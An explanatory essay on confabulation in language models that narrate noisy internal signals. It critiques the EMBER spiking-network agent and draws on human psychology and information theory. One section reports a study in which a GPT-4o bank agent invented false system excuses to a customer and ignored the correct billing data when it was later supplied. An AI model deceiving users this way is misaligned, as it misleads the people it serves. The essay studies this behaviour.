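# Confabulation and prompt-order bias in language models that narrate noisy internal signals

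## An agent that writes about its own noisy signals

Some AI systems use a language model to describe an internal signal, such as the firing of a simulated neural network, the numbers inside another language model, or the model's own state. The text can be coherent even when the signal carries very little information. If the signal did not determine what the text says about it, the model has confabulated. A separate problem arises when the same model also chooses what the system does next, because reordering the options in its instructions can change its choice. Researchers call this an order effect.

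Both problems appear in a small system from April 2026. In *EMBER*, Savage (2026) connected a network of 220,000 simulated neurons to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The neurons kept firing when nobody was talking to the system. When they fired strongly enough, the language model received a description of the firing, picked an action from a short menu and wrote accompanying text. Over three days, this produced 22 journal entries and one message that nobody had asked for. Savage, an independent researcher, took these results as preliminary evidence that learned neural activity can trigger and shape an agent's behaviour, but conceded that the model may have been making up a story about noise.

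### What the language model sees

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A Claude token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A model first learns to predict the next word from the words before it in a vast body of text, and further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions. The trained model still only takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

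Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely tokens, while at a higher one it picks rarer tokens more often. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. A single answer is therefore only one of those the model could have given, which matters for a system whose most striking result is a single message.

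The prompt is the text given to the model, such as a question, an instruction or a whole conversation history. Developers can also supply a system prompt, which the University of Virginia describes as a hidden prompt that sets the model's behaviour for the entire conversation, including its tone, role and safety limits.

To turn a prompt into output, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read or alter these numbers, called activations. Savage had no such access because Sonnet 4.6 is a closed-weights model, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, so the model received all its information about the spiking network as text in a prompt.

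An agent is a language model connected to software that can carry out actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer specifies the available actions, the model decides when and how to call them, and other code runs them, because the model can only output a request. The list of actions is part of the prompt, so its order and wording enter the same calculation of next-token probabilities as the rest of the text.

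### From conversation to firing to text

EMBER's network has 5,000 sensory neurons, 150,000 for concepts, 25,000 for categories, 10,000 for broader patterns, and 30,000 inhibitory neurons that suppress the others. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time, and emits a spike when the total crosses a threshold.

The system takes in conversation through an embedding model, which turns each passage into 1,024 numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each sensory neuron has a random preferred direction in the embedding space. The system measures how well the passage lines up with each direction, standardises the scores, and lets only the top 14% of sensory neurons (700 of them) fire, with the best match firing fastest. In a test on 100 concepts from five subject areas, the firing pattern kept 82.2% of the embeddings' separation between areas. Savage reports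 no comparable figure for the step from the firing to the words the model writes about it.

The connections among the concept neurons change through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule from neuroscience. If neuron A fires shortly before neuron B, the connection from A to B strengthens. If A fires shortly after B, it weakens. The strengthening fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, while the weakening has a time constant of 30 milliseconds and a peak 5% larger. If the fading is exponential, as is usual for this rule, randomly timed spikes weaken a connection about 1.6 times as much as they strengthen it (1.05 × 30 against 20). A connection therefore grows only if the two neurons keep firing in the same order. A global reward signal, which depends on how salient the conversation is, must also arrive before any weight changes.

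The system assigns a population of concept neurons to each person who talks to it. During a conversation, the software stimulates that population just before the populations for the topics under discussion, which strengthens the connections from the person to the topics. Savage expects that when the system is idle, activity will also spread from a topic back to the person who would find it interesting. It isn't obvious how this would happen, because the timing rule alone would weaken the connections from topics to people.

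Without noise, the network would stop firing when the conversation ended, because it would have no input. Savage therefore added random noise to each neuron, enough for about 0.9 spontaneous spikes per second. A chance spike can travel along a learned connection and set off other neurons. Idle activity thus begins with random events, and what the network has learned affects only where the activity spreads from there.

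The software records an impulse when a concept's neurons fire at more than three times their baseline rate without direct stimulation. Three or more detections of the same concept within five minutes trigger a reflection, in which the software sends Sonnet 4.6 a prompt containing the impulse pattern and a standing description of the agent's identity, drives and values. Every prompt also includes the five most recent entries from the agent's journal, plus older entries that match the active concepts. The model replies with one of four actions. `journal` writes a private entry, `reach_out` sends the user a message, `continue` adds another message to a conversation, and `silent` does nothing.

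Nobody appears to have trained the model for this job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* describes a general-purpose model for coding, computer use, planning and office work, and according to the company's glossary, its API does not offer fine-tuning. The model had to rely on its general training to interpret multiples of baseline.

### Three days of output

Savage started the system with no learned weights and, over three days, typed in 25 scripted messages about AI, biology, music, cooking and philosophy. The sessions were at least eight hours apart. The script left two conversation threads unresolved to test whether they would generate impulses.

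The system generated 24 impulses within 15 minutes of the end of the first conversation, but its first action took 9.3 hours. By then the user and the system had had seven exchanges, five in the morning and two in the evening, with an eight-hour gap between them. In the log, the population for the user, labelled `person:Liam`, fired at 23.3, 19.4 and 20.2 times baseline, and a concept labelled `self:growth` fired at 62.4 times baseline. The model picked `reach_out` and wrote that it had "been thinking more about our discussion on associative memory versus pattern matching".

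Minutes later, the same cluster of impulses led the agent to write a journal entry. It began with "The persistent activation of Liam's ID in my subconscious feels significant." The agent then turned to the idea that current AI architectures may be limited more by being static than by a lack of scale.

By the end of the script, the count was 23 actions, made up of 22 journal entries and the message. This count omits a network-driven `continue` that Savage includes when comparing conditions. There is also no figure for `silent`, so a reader cannot tell how often the model received a pattern and did nothing with it.

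Savage then ran the same script with only the spiking network switched off, keeping the language model, the identity description, the journal and the other text memory.

| | Network on | Network off |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted messages (`reach_out`) | 1 | 0 |
| Continuations | 1 | 1 |
| References to earlier subjects, per reply about cooking | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Journal entries with tags | 75% | 33% |
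| Duplicate journal entries | 0 | 2 |

Replies on the first day were also 18% longer with the network on. In the philosophy session, the agent with the network used mastery in cooking to make an argument about conscious experience, while the agent without it mentioned earlier topics mostly as analogies. Savage interprets these differences as what the network adds beyond a written memory.

That may be right, but each condition ran only once. Two runs of the same condition would also differ because of sampling, and nobody has measured by how much. The first row has a worse problem. Switching off the network also switched off impulse detection, which wakes the model between conversations. Without it, the model never received the reflection prompt and so could not pick `reach_out`, which means the zero follows more or less directly from the set-up. A fairer comparison would have woken the model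 at the same moments without giving it the network's pattern.

### When to act, which action, what words

Savage's central claim is that the network's activity can "trigger and shape" what the language model does. This conflates three questions, for which the evidence is quite different: what determined when the agent acted, which action it took, and what words it used.

The case for the network's influence is strongest on timing. Other agents act without a user's message because a timer triggers them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, runs its model every 30 minutes by default, with a standard prompt to return a fixed all-clear code if nothing needs attention. In EMBER, an action becomes possible when neural firing crosses a threshold, and a timestamped log records every step from synapse to action. The logged rates are far above the threshold of three, so the first message does not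 look like a borderline case.

It is harder to tell how much the morning's learning affected the timing of the message. Savage attributes the message to associations from nine hours earlier, "with no intervening messages", but the timeline in the same paper puts two exchanges between the idle period and the message. The agent took no action during eight hours of idling. It crossed the threshold only after the evening exchanges, which would have stimulated the Liam population directly and may have affected the timing as much as the weights from the morning did. The agent also had only one user, so the fact that it contacted "a specific person" means less than it seems.

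The case that the network determined the agent's choice of action is weak, and the strongest evidence against it comes from Savage's own results. The same cluster of impulses preceded both the message and, minutes later, the journal entry, so the pattern did not determine the action. Savage suggests that `reach_out` may need a stronger or more specific pattern than `journal`. But during later overnight idling, the person population fired at 39.4 and 48.6 times baseline, about twice the rates that preceded the message, and a concept for the agent's relationships fired at 51.8 times baseline, yet the agent sent no second message. The pattern before the first message may have been more specific, but it was not stronger for the person concept, which mattered most.

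Language models without a spiking network also send unprompted messages. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory store, a way to message a human operator, and no task. Claude Sonnet 4, an older relative of EMBER's model, sent an average of 8.3 messages over ten cycles, while OpenAI's O3 sent 0.7. The set-up differs from EMBER's in many ways, and the prompt told the models that they could write to the operator. But all six got the same prompt, and the gap between the models is still large.

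The wording of the prompt also seems to matter. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) built six agents on OpenClaw, two of them using Sonnet 4.6, and ran them for about twelve weeks. At first the agents did almost nothing except reply. The team then removed a default of staying silent when idle and a clause stating that the agent had no independent goals, and changed the agent's identity from personal assistant to "artificial life". Unprompted messages then rose steeply. Other parts of the system changed during the same run, so the team do not claim to have isolated the cause, but they think the new wording plausibly drove much of the increase.

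Cleaner evidence comes from *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), which gave ten models a menu of seven actions and a folder of public-service records that only the agent could change. Apart from sampling, behaviour could vary only with the model, the prompt and the records. Under open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", 18.7% of runs produced a document or a task of the agent's own choosing. With an explicit instruction to write a summary, 86.0% did. The open-ended rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models. These results suggest looking first at the model and the prompt to explain EMBER's choices, though they don't show that its firing patterns had no influence.

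EMBER's prompt favoured journaling over contacting the user. It listed journaling first and made contact conditional on something "feeling worth sharing". Savage acknowledges a "prompt-ordering bias" among the work's limits. In the results, however, Savage counts the prompt's framing in the system's favour, because the model went against that default when it picked `reach_out`. Savage also claims there that the architecture "does not bias toward or against any action". That can be true only if "architecture" excludes the prompt, which is where the model is given its list of actions.

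The argument from default framing has some merit, because an outcome that goes against the prompt's push is better evidence of another cause than one that goes along with it. But that cause could be sampling. If the prompt made `journal` likely and `reach_out` merely unlikely, an occasional `reach_out` over a couple of dozen draws would be unsurprising, whatever the neurons were doing. The 22 journal entries went along with the framing, so they are weak evidence that the network influenced the choice. The results also don't show that menu order alone caused the imbalance, because the condition on outside contact pushes the same way and Savage did not report a run with the menu rearranged.

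For the message, the reported signal consists of two labels, Liam and growth, each with a multiple of its baseline. The message is about associative memory and pattern matching. Other concepts may also have fired, but the account of the event mentions none that would point to that subject. The subject had come up in the morning's conversation, and the model could also have drawn it from the agent's text memory.

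The journal entry stays closer to the signal. Its opening correctly restates the reading, that the population for Liam kept firing, but the numbers don't support "in my subconscious" or "feels significant". "Significant" is also Savage's technical term for impulses that pass the threshold, so the model may simply have picked up the word from its prompt.

Models write about themselves even with no signal to interpret. In Szeider's experiment, all six runs on Anthropic's models turned to the agent's own nature or thought processes, while all six on OpenAI's models built projects. One agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead, and explained the wrong prediction by reporting a "strong internal pull" to consult its identity before acting, though nobody had measured such a pull.

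Savage also chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had shown "proto-introspective tendencies" in earlier work, so the model was selected partly for its tendency to write this sort of prose. Tests with other models were still under way when the paper appeared. Every prompt includes recent journal entries, so a phrase from one entry can shape the next without any influence from the neurons.

Savage acknowledges that the model "may confabulate coherent narrative over noisy impulse signals". The run with the network off partly supports this. The agent still kept a journal, and its entries typically named the person, summarised the topic and added a small reflection, so a readable entry is not evidence of an underlying signal. These entries were more repetitive than those written with the network on, which is some evidence that the firing influenced the text. It is weak evidence that the text described the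 firing correctly, because almost any changing list of concepts in the prompt would make the entries more varied.

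## What confabulation is and what it is not

The word "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes patients who recall events that never happened and believe the memories are real. Psychologists later extended it to healthy people who give wrong explanations for their own behaviour. To cover an agent like EMBER, the definition can't depend on having a memory or a brain. A statement is a confabulation if the speaker presents it as a report of something that did not determine its content, and does not intend to deceive.

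One way to test the second condition is to change what the report describes, keep everything else the same, and see whether the report changes to match. When EMBER's model wrote its journal entry about Liam, the population for Liam was firing strongly. If the model would still have written about Liam with that population quiet and a concept for cooking firing instead, then the entry was not a report of the firing, even though it matched.

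A change in the text doesn't show that a model is reading its signal, since the model could write a new story for every firing pattern without any of the stories having much to do with the patterns. Sampling also changes the text, so a fair comparison needs many outputs for each signal. Let P(r | s, c) be the probability that the model writes report r given signal s and the rest of the prompt, c. If this probability is the same for every possible signal, the signal contributed nothing and any reading of it is pure confabulation. Most real narrations probably mix claims that follow the signal with claims that don't.

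Variants of the test apply to the other two conditions. A text counts as a report if it should change when the signal changes. A journal entry about what the neurons did should change, while a poem that a user requested need not. The test for intent to deceive changes the speaker's motives instead of the signal. A liar with nothing left to gain can report the signal correctly, but removing motives doesn't help someone who is confabulating, because no motive was keeping them from the truth.

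### Stockings, shovels and swapped faces

The best-known demonstration in healthy people was an accident. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which the researchers tried and failed to influence people with scents. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

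The effect was large, but position did not decide every choice. In *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani quote the shares from a follow-up paper as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. About 21 people therefore chose the right-most pair, compared with 13 expected by chance, so many of them might have chosen it regardless of its position. Still, the pairs were identical, so anyone who praised one pair's quality over the others was not reporting a real difference.

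Later studies disagree about which position people favour, and some find a preference for the middle. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that which hand people use matters more than an item's position. In one of their earlier experiments, people who had to use their right hand took 62% of items from the right-most row, while people who had to use their left took 63% from the left-most. If hand use also explains the stocking choices, Nisbett and Wilson were wrong about the cause, but the shoppers' explanations would be no more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson raise a more serious worry that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly.

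Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behavior by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by detecting the actual cause. Their best evidence is that, in several studies, observers who had only read a description of the experiment predicted influences that closely matched the ones participants reported. The participants' reports therefore needed no information that an outsider lacked. This suggests a second version of the test, in which the signal is withheld from a narrator to see whether it produces the same text.

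*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study is evidence about people's knowledge of the causes of a decision, not about their introspection of the decision process. This is a fair reply to sweeping claims about introspection, and a reminder that a report is confabulated only relative to some particular thing. A shopper could correctly report having compared the pairs from left to right and still be wrong about what caused the choice.

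In split-brain patients, the missing information has an anatomical cause. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts a famous experiment from the work of neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, in which a patient's left hemisphere was shown a chicken claw and the right a snow scene. The patient then pointed to matching cards, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The speaking hemisphere had received the image of the claw and could see the shovel, but it had no access to the snow scene. When the experimenter asked about the choices, the patient replied that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

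*Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that the patient could have answered "I don't know". If the right hemisphere had seen a garden bed instead of snow and the left hand had still pointed to the shovel, the speaking hemisphere would have had the same information and presumably given the same answer. A more recent paper, *Visual integration across fixation*, reports that split-brain patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their visual field, so some information does pass between the hemispheres. But the patient could have known that something had appeared on the left without knowing that it was snow.

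Nisbett and Wilson could show a mismatch only across a group of shoppers, not in any one shopper's answer. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show one in an individual's answer. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The team dropped two participants who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time. Including every later sign of detection, the total was no more than 26%.

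Some of the explanations could only refer to the rejected face. In the paper's example, a person picks a blonde woman and then cites the other woman's dark hair as the reason. Other explanations referred to the face originally chosen, as when someone now holding a picture of a solemn face praised the woman's smile. Still others, such as "she has a nice face", fit both photographs and so can't be assigned to either.

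Independent raters, who didn't know which trials involved a swap, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. This is probably the most useful result of the three experiments for anyone reading an agent's journal, because it means that a confident and specific tone doesn't show whether a report is genuine. Johansson and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that people's ordinary explanations are mostly confabulated too. Their method can't settle this, because on an ordinary trial the participant is holding the face they chose.

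Capgras syndrome, unlike these experiments, involves a real signal with an invented explanation. People with the syndrome insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. On the usual account, a familiar face has stopped feeling familiar. That feeling of unfamiliarity is real, and a report of it would change if the feeling went away, but the impostor is confabulated. In *What Xenophanes told Xenocrates*, a published conversation with Claude, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that Capgras is a better model for language models' errors than the memory disorders that "confabulation" originally described. This is an analogy, not clinical evidence, but it fits EMBER's entry about Liam rather well, because that entry paired a correct reading with an invented subconscious.

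### Hallucinations, lies, guesses and fiction

Suppose an agent writes "Liam has been on my mind since this morning." A reader can't tell from the sentence alone what kind of statement it is. If the user asked for a story and the agent is playing a character, the sentence is fiction, and no firing pattern in the network could make it wrong. It becomes a problem only if somebody later treats it as a report of the network's activity.

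The agent might instead have had only the day's conversation log, and guessed that Liam was the most active concept because he had written twice. This is an honest inference if the text presents it as a guess and gives the grounds. If the text omits "probably" and doesn't mention the log, the same guess becomes a confabulated reading. If the agent had a reading showing that Liam's population was quiet, but wrote the sentence anyway to flatter him, the sentence would be a lie.

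"Hallucination" is the more common word for a language model's false statements. A reader can identify a hallucination by comparing the text with the facts or a source document, but identifying a confabulation requires asking what produced the text. The two often overlap. A made-up citation is a hallucination, and it is also a confabulation if the model offers it as a report of the published literature. But a confabulated sentence can happen to be true, and a model that copies a wrong number from a faulty log writes something false without confabulating about the log. Harnad also prefers "confabulation" for these errors. In the same conversation, Claude supports this choice by saying that "hallucination" suggests false perception, whereas the model is producing plausible text.

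An explanation is unfaithful if it omits or misstates what caused the output. The shoppers' explanations were unfaithful, and language models produce similar ones when the order of a list drives their choice. However, an explanation can be unfaithful without inventing anything. A shopper who said "I don't know, I just liked that pair" would only have omitted the effect of position.

### A statistical use of the same word

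Some machine-learning researchers use "confabulation" in a quite different sense. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, a model might name the right target for a cancer drug on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, with the question unchanged. This definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently, perhaps because it learned them from bad training data.

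Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

In the simplest version, pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0 bits. If five mean one thing and five another, it is 1 bit. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

Measuring entropy across resampled answers works for factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer will often give several different ones. It can fail to detect a confabulated narration, because resampling varies the randomness but holds the signal fixed. For example, a prompt might list Liam among the active concepts and describe an agent that cares about its relationships. The model might write that it misses Liam in all ten samples, for an entropy of zero. If it would write the same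 thing whenever his name appeared, at any firing rate, then all ten statements about how strongly he is on its mind are confabulated. Entropy can also be high when every report follows the firing, since a complicated signal might support one accurate report about Liam and another about growth.

Stable invention occurs in practice. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) ran a customer-service agent at temperature zero, and it still made up technical excuses. They conclude that the invention was the model's most likely continuation, not an accident of sampling.

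### Hard cases

A story that is true by luck still counts as confabulation, and one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows why. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then answer questions such as naming a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. But for some answers nobody claimed an influence, and for others up to 2.4 times as many students claimed one as were estimated to have been influenced. Some of the students who agreed must have been right, but their agreement had little to do with whether the pairs had influenced them.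 Similarly, EMBER had a single user, so a model that wrote about Liam every time would often be right.

A story can be right in theme and wrong in detail, so it makes sense to apply the test to each claim separately. If a narration says that Liam was active because of an unresolved question about music, the claim that he was active may follow the signal, while the explanation comes from the journal or has no source. A single verdict on the whole text would hide this difference. Vague claims need particular care, because a sentence that would fit any firing pattern can't be wrong about the one that occurred. Like "she has a nice face", it provides no evidence that the narrator used the signal.

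**An accurate report of a state that someone else planted** is not confabulation. If an experimenter stimulates the Liam population directly and the model reports that it is active, the report follows the state, however the state came about. Experimenters rely on this when they plant a concept inside a language model to see whether the model can name it. But if the model adds that the population is active because it has missed Liam, that explanation is confabulated.

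Confabulation is harder to identify when someone supplies a false reading without changing the underlying state. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray in which people with a fear of snakes heard sounds that they took to be their own heartbeat. The sounds sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. Someone who then reported a steady heart at the snakes would have described the sounds correctly but been wrong about their heart because of the equipment. For an agent, this means checking whether the narration matches the numbers the model received, and checking separately whether those numbers describe the network.

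**An agent may invent an outside obstacle when its rules conflict.** This is the hardest of the four cases. Rodríguez and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the role of a bank agent that had to help customers with their bills but could not open the billing records. They gradually removed its honest options, such as admitting to being an AI or referring the customer elsewhere. In one session the agent told the customer that a hand-off between the main record system and the billing module was taking longer than expected. Its prompt mentioned no billing module, only a single screen with a loading symbol. Such inventions appeared in six of eight 60-turn sessions, in 1 to 30 turns each.

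The agent clearly offered the excuse as a report, and no hand-off determined what it said. After the agent had made three such statements, the researchers added the correct billing data to the conversation, and the agent ignored it. When they added the data before the agent had invented anything, the agent used it. Each result comes from a single trial, so the pattern needs replication.

It is hard to tell whether the agent intended to deceive. It invented nothing in 360 turns with the honest exits still open, so its statements depended on what it stood to gain by them. By the test above, that looks more like lying than confabulation. But a model can produce a convenient falsehood without any plan to mislead, because the rules have made every honest answer less likely. The prompts make intent even harder to judge, since earlier steps had allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and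 hinted at inventing obstacles. An agent that follows such hints is partly writing fiction on request, though the customer doesn't know it. Rodríguez and colleagues use the word "fabrication", which is safer here because it leaves the question of intent open.

### Whether the word assumes a mind

One can reasonably object to using a term from human psychology for language models. Harnad points out that neurological patients feel something. They may defend their stories, sometimes violently, because contradiction distresses them. Harnad holds that a language model feels nothing and has no such stake in its story, and that its training pushes it to apologise and agree as soon as someone objects. If distress is essential to confabulation, then calling a model's output confabulation suggests an inner life for which the output is no evidence.

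The definition doesn't mention feelings, and its second condition can be tested with inputs and outputs alone. The human experiments worked the same way. Johansson and colleagues swapped a photograph and recorded what people said, without access to their thoughts. The test would be even easier in EMBER, because the firing reaches the model as text that an experimenter can edit. Whether something counts as a report can also be checked publicly, because it depends on what the prompt requested and how the software presents the answer.

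This reply is weakest on the third condition. Intent is a psychological notion, and changing a model's incentives gives only indirect evidence about it. This makes little practical difference for most narrations of internal signals, because nobody has given the model a reason to mislead. It does matter for the bank agent, whose inputs and outputs can show that the excuse ignored the facts but not whether it was a confabulation or a lie.

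## Why a noisy signal yields a coherent story

A language model writes text that is probable given its whole prompt. A noisy signal hardly changes which text is probable, so the model writes roughly what it would have written without the signal. The story is coherent because the model learned from mostly coherent text. Nobody has tested this argument on a spiking network like EMBER's, but researchers have tested most of its steps on brain recordings, audio, missing images and made-up data.

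### Narration as inference

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each story after the signal has arrived:

P(story | signal) ∝ P(signal | story) × P(story)

The prior, P(story), is how likely the model was to write that story before it received the signal. The likelihood, P(signal | story), is how well the signal fits the story. Multiplying the two for each candidate story and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, P(story | signal).

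Suppose an agent like EMBER has only three possible journal entries, with these invented numbers:

| Entry | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liam is on my mind | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.676 |
| I keep thinking about my own growth | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.055 | 0.266 |
| This looks like background noise | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.012 | 0.058 |

The signal fits the third entry only slightly better than the others, so the model writes about Liam 68% of the time instead of 70%. At temperature zero, it would write about him every time. The noise entry would become more likely than the other two combined only if the signal fit it more than 19 times better than it fit them. A reader of the journal sees only a sentence about Liam, without these probabilities.

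Nobody has shown that language models do this arithmetic. The formula describes an ideal reader, whereas a real model's likelihoods depend on what it learned in training. Sonnet 4.6 presumably never learned which firing patterns go with which thoughts. A model that can't read the signal would assign nearly equal likelihoods even if the signal were perfectly clean, so noise isn't necessary for a coherent but empty story.

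### The information limit

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any narrator can do. If a source X affects a story R only through a signal S, then

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; S)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This result is called the data processing inequality. Rewriting a signal can lose information about its source but can't add any.

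Suppose a network is equally likely to be in either of two states, and a signal indicates the right one 55% of the time. The signal carries about 0.007 bits about the state, and no narrator can use one such signal to name the state correctly more than 55% of the time. But to write a journal entry that reliably identifies which of 16 equally likely reasons led to thinking about Liam, a narrator would need four bits.

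The limit is less strict in a real agent, because the prompt also contains a journal and a record of conversations. The same conversations shaped the network, so a story based on them can be right about the network in ways that the signal could not support. The limit applies again when the rest of the prompt is held fixed. It implies that the extra detail in a story came from somewhere other than the signal, though that detail may still be true.

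### Replacing the signal with noise

The experiments closest to EMBER's situation come from research on turning brain activity into text. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and the recordings are very noisy. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three systems that decode EEG into sentences random numbers instead of EEG recordings.

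An older decoder produced the same sentence for every input, so it recovered 2.04% of the meaningful words in the target texts whether it received real recordings or noise. When noise replaced the recordings, a newer decoder called GLIM dropped from 1.24% to 0.56% but still produced fluent sentences that began with phrases like "He was". The team's own decoder, SemKey, must use the EEG features to generate every token. With noise, its score fell from 2.71% to 0.04% and its output was gibberish.

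Gibberish is more useful than a coherent sentence to anyone who wants to know whether a signal contained something. The scores can also be misleading. The older decoder beat GLIM on real recordings while ignoring them completely, because the one sentence it always produced contained common words.

The prior is easier to see in speech recognition. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) played 301,317 recordings without speech to Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these transcripts were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching", which the team attribute to Whisper's training on video transcripts. When they changed the length of a recording, at most 31% of the invented transcripts matched the one for the original, so the kind of sound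 did not determine the words.

These systems were trained on the signals they decoded, so a general-purpose model that was not trained on firing rates should, if anything, depend more on its prior.

### Where the detail comes from

Detail that the signal doesn't supply may come from what the model has learned about stories in general, in which people have motives and events have causes. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge inside three small models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found features, meaning recurring patterns in the activations, that were more active on story-like text, and then switched these features off.

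Gemma's and Llama's writing became much less story-like (GPT-2 Small's was too incoherent for this test). On a five-point scale for agency, which measures the prominence of characters who act and experience things, scores fell by 1.86 points for Gemma and 1.53 for Llama. Switching off the same number of random features lowered scores by only 0.36 points for Gemma and 0.06 for Llama. In one example, Llama was asked for a story about repairing a bicycle and gave general advice on repairing bicycles.

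If the same features also drive confabulation, switching them off should make a model favour true or well-supported answers. Compared with switching off random features, doing so raised accuracy by 2.8 and 2.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.0 points on FaithDial, which tests whether a model prefers replies that stick to a supplied text. A similar test, BEGIN, showed no clear change. All three tests scored prepared answers rather than free writing. The study is good evidence that models contain features for producing narrative, but only weak evidence that these features cause confabulation.

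The labels in the prompt are a more obvious source. Nothing about a spike refers to growth, but Savage's software named a group of neurons `self:growth`, and the model associates that name with what it learned in training about personal growth. If the software had called the same group `concept_4471`, the model could still have reported that the group was firing at 62.4 times baseline, but nothing would have prompted it to write about self-improvement. Savage didn't report such a run, although it would take little effort.

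In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) provide some evidence of how much models infer from a label. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, typically a job and a hobby or two, and set them six personal writing tasks. Another model then judged each of the 143,616 resulting claims about the users, counting a claim as over-inference if it had no basis in the three facts or rested only on a stereotype. A human agreed with its verdicts on 95% of a sample of 400 claims.

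The over-inference rate was 27% for suggesting a birthday gift, where a stated hobby is enough information, and 58% for describing the user's home. When told only that the user was a software engineer, models described a modern, functional apartment. Across all tasks, claims with no basis at all (about 31%) were more common than claims based on a stereotype (10.5%).

These rates probably overstate how often the models misreport the information they have, because someone who asks a model to describe a home it has no information about is partly asking for fiction. But the description is no longer harmless if a memory system stores it as facts about the user.

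### Why "I can't tell" is unlikely

In the worked example, the entry about background noise lost mainly because its prior was only 0.05. The wording of a prompt can lower this prior. If a prompt asks what a signal means, the expected reply gives a meaning rather than reporting noise.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by asking leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without supplying the images. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", which presupposes both an X-ray and a fracture. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the team added instructions of the kind researchers commonly use in such tests, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

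The invented images were atypical. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again with no image attached. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model diagnosed diseases far more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. A model's prior reflects the text that usually follows such a request, which can differ greatly from what doctors usually find.

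A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the image, either. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that the model has two modes, and that in one of them it behaves as though an image exists. A simpler explanation is that mentioning the missing image changes which text is probable, as any other change to the prompt would.

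Training may lower the prior on "I can't tell" still further. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always the better policy. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

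Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1−p)t/(1−t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and the 25% guess now has an expected score of −2.

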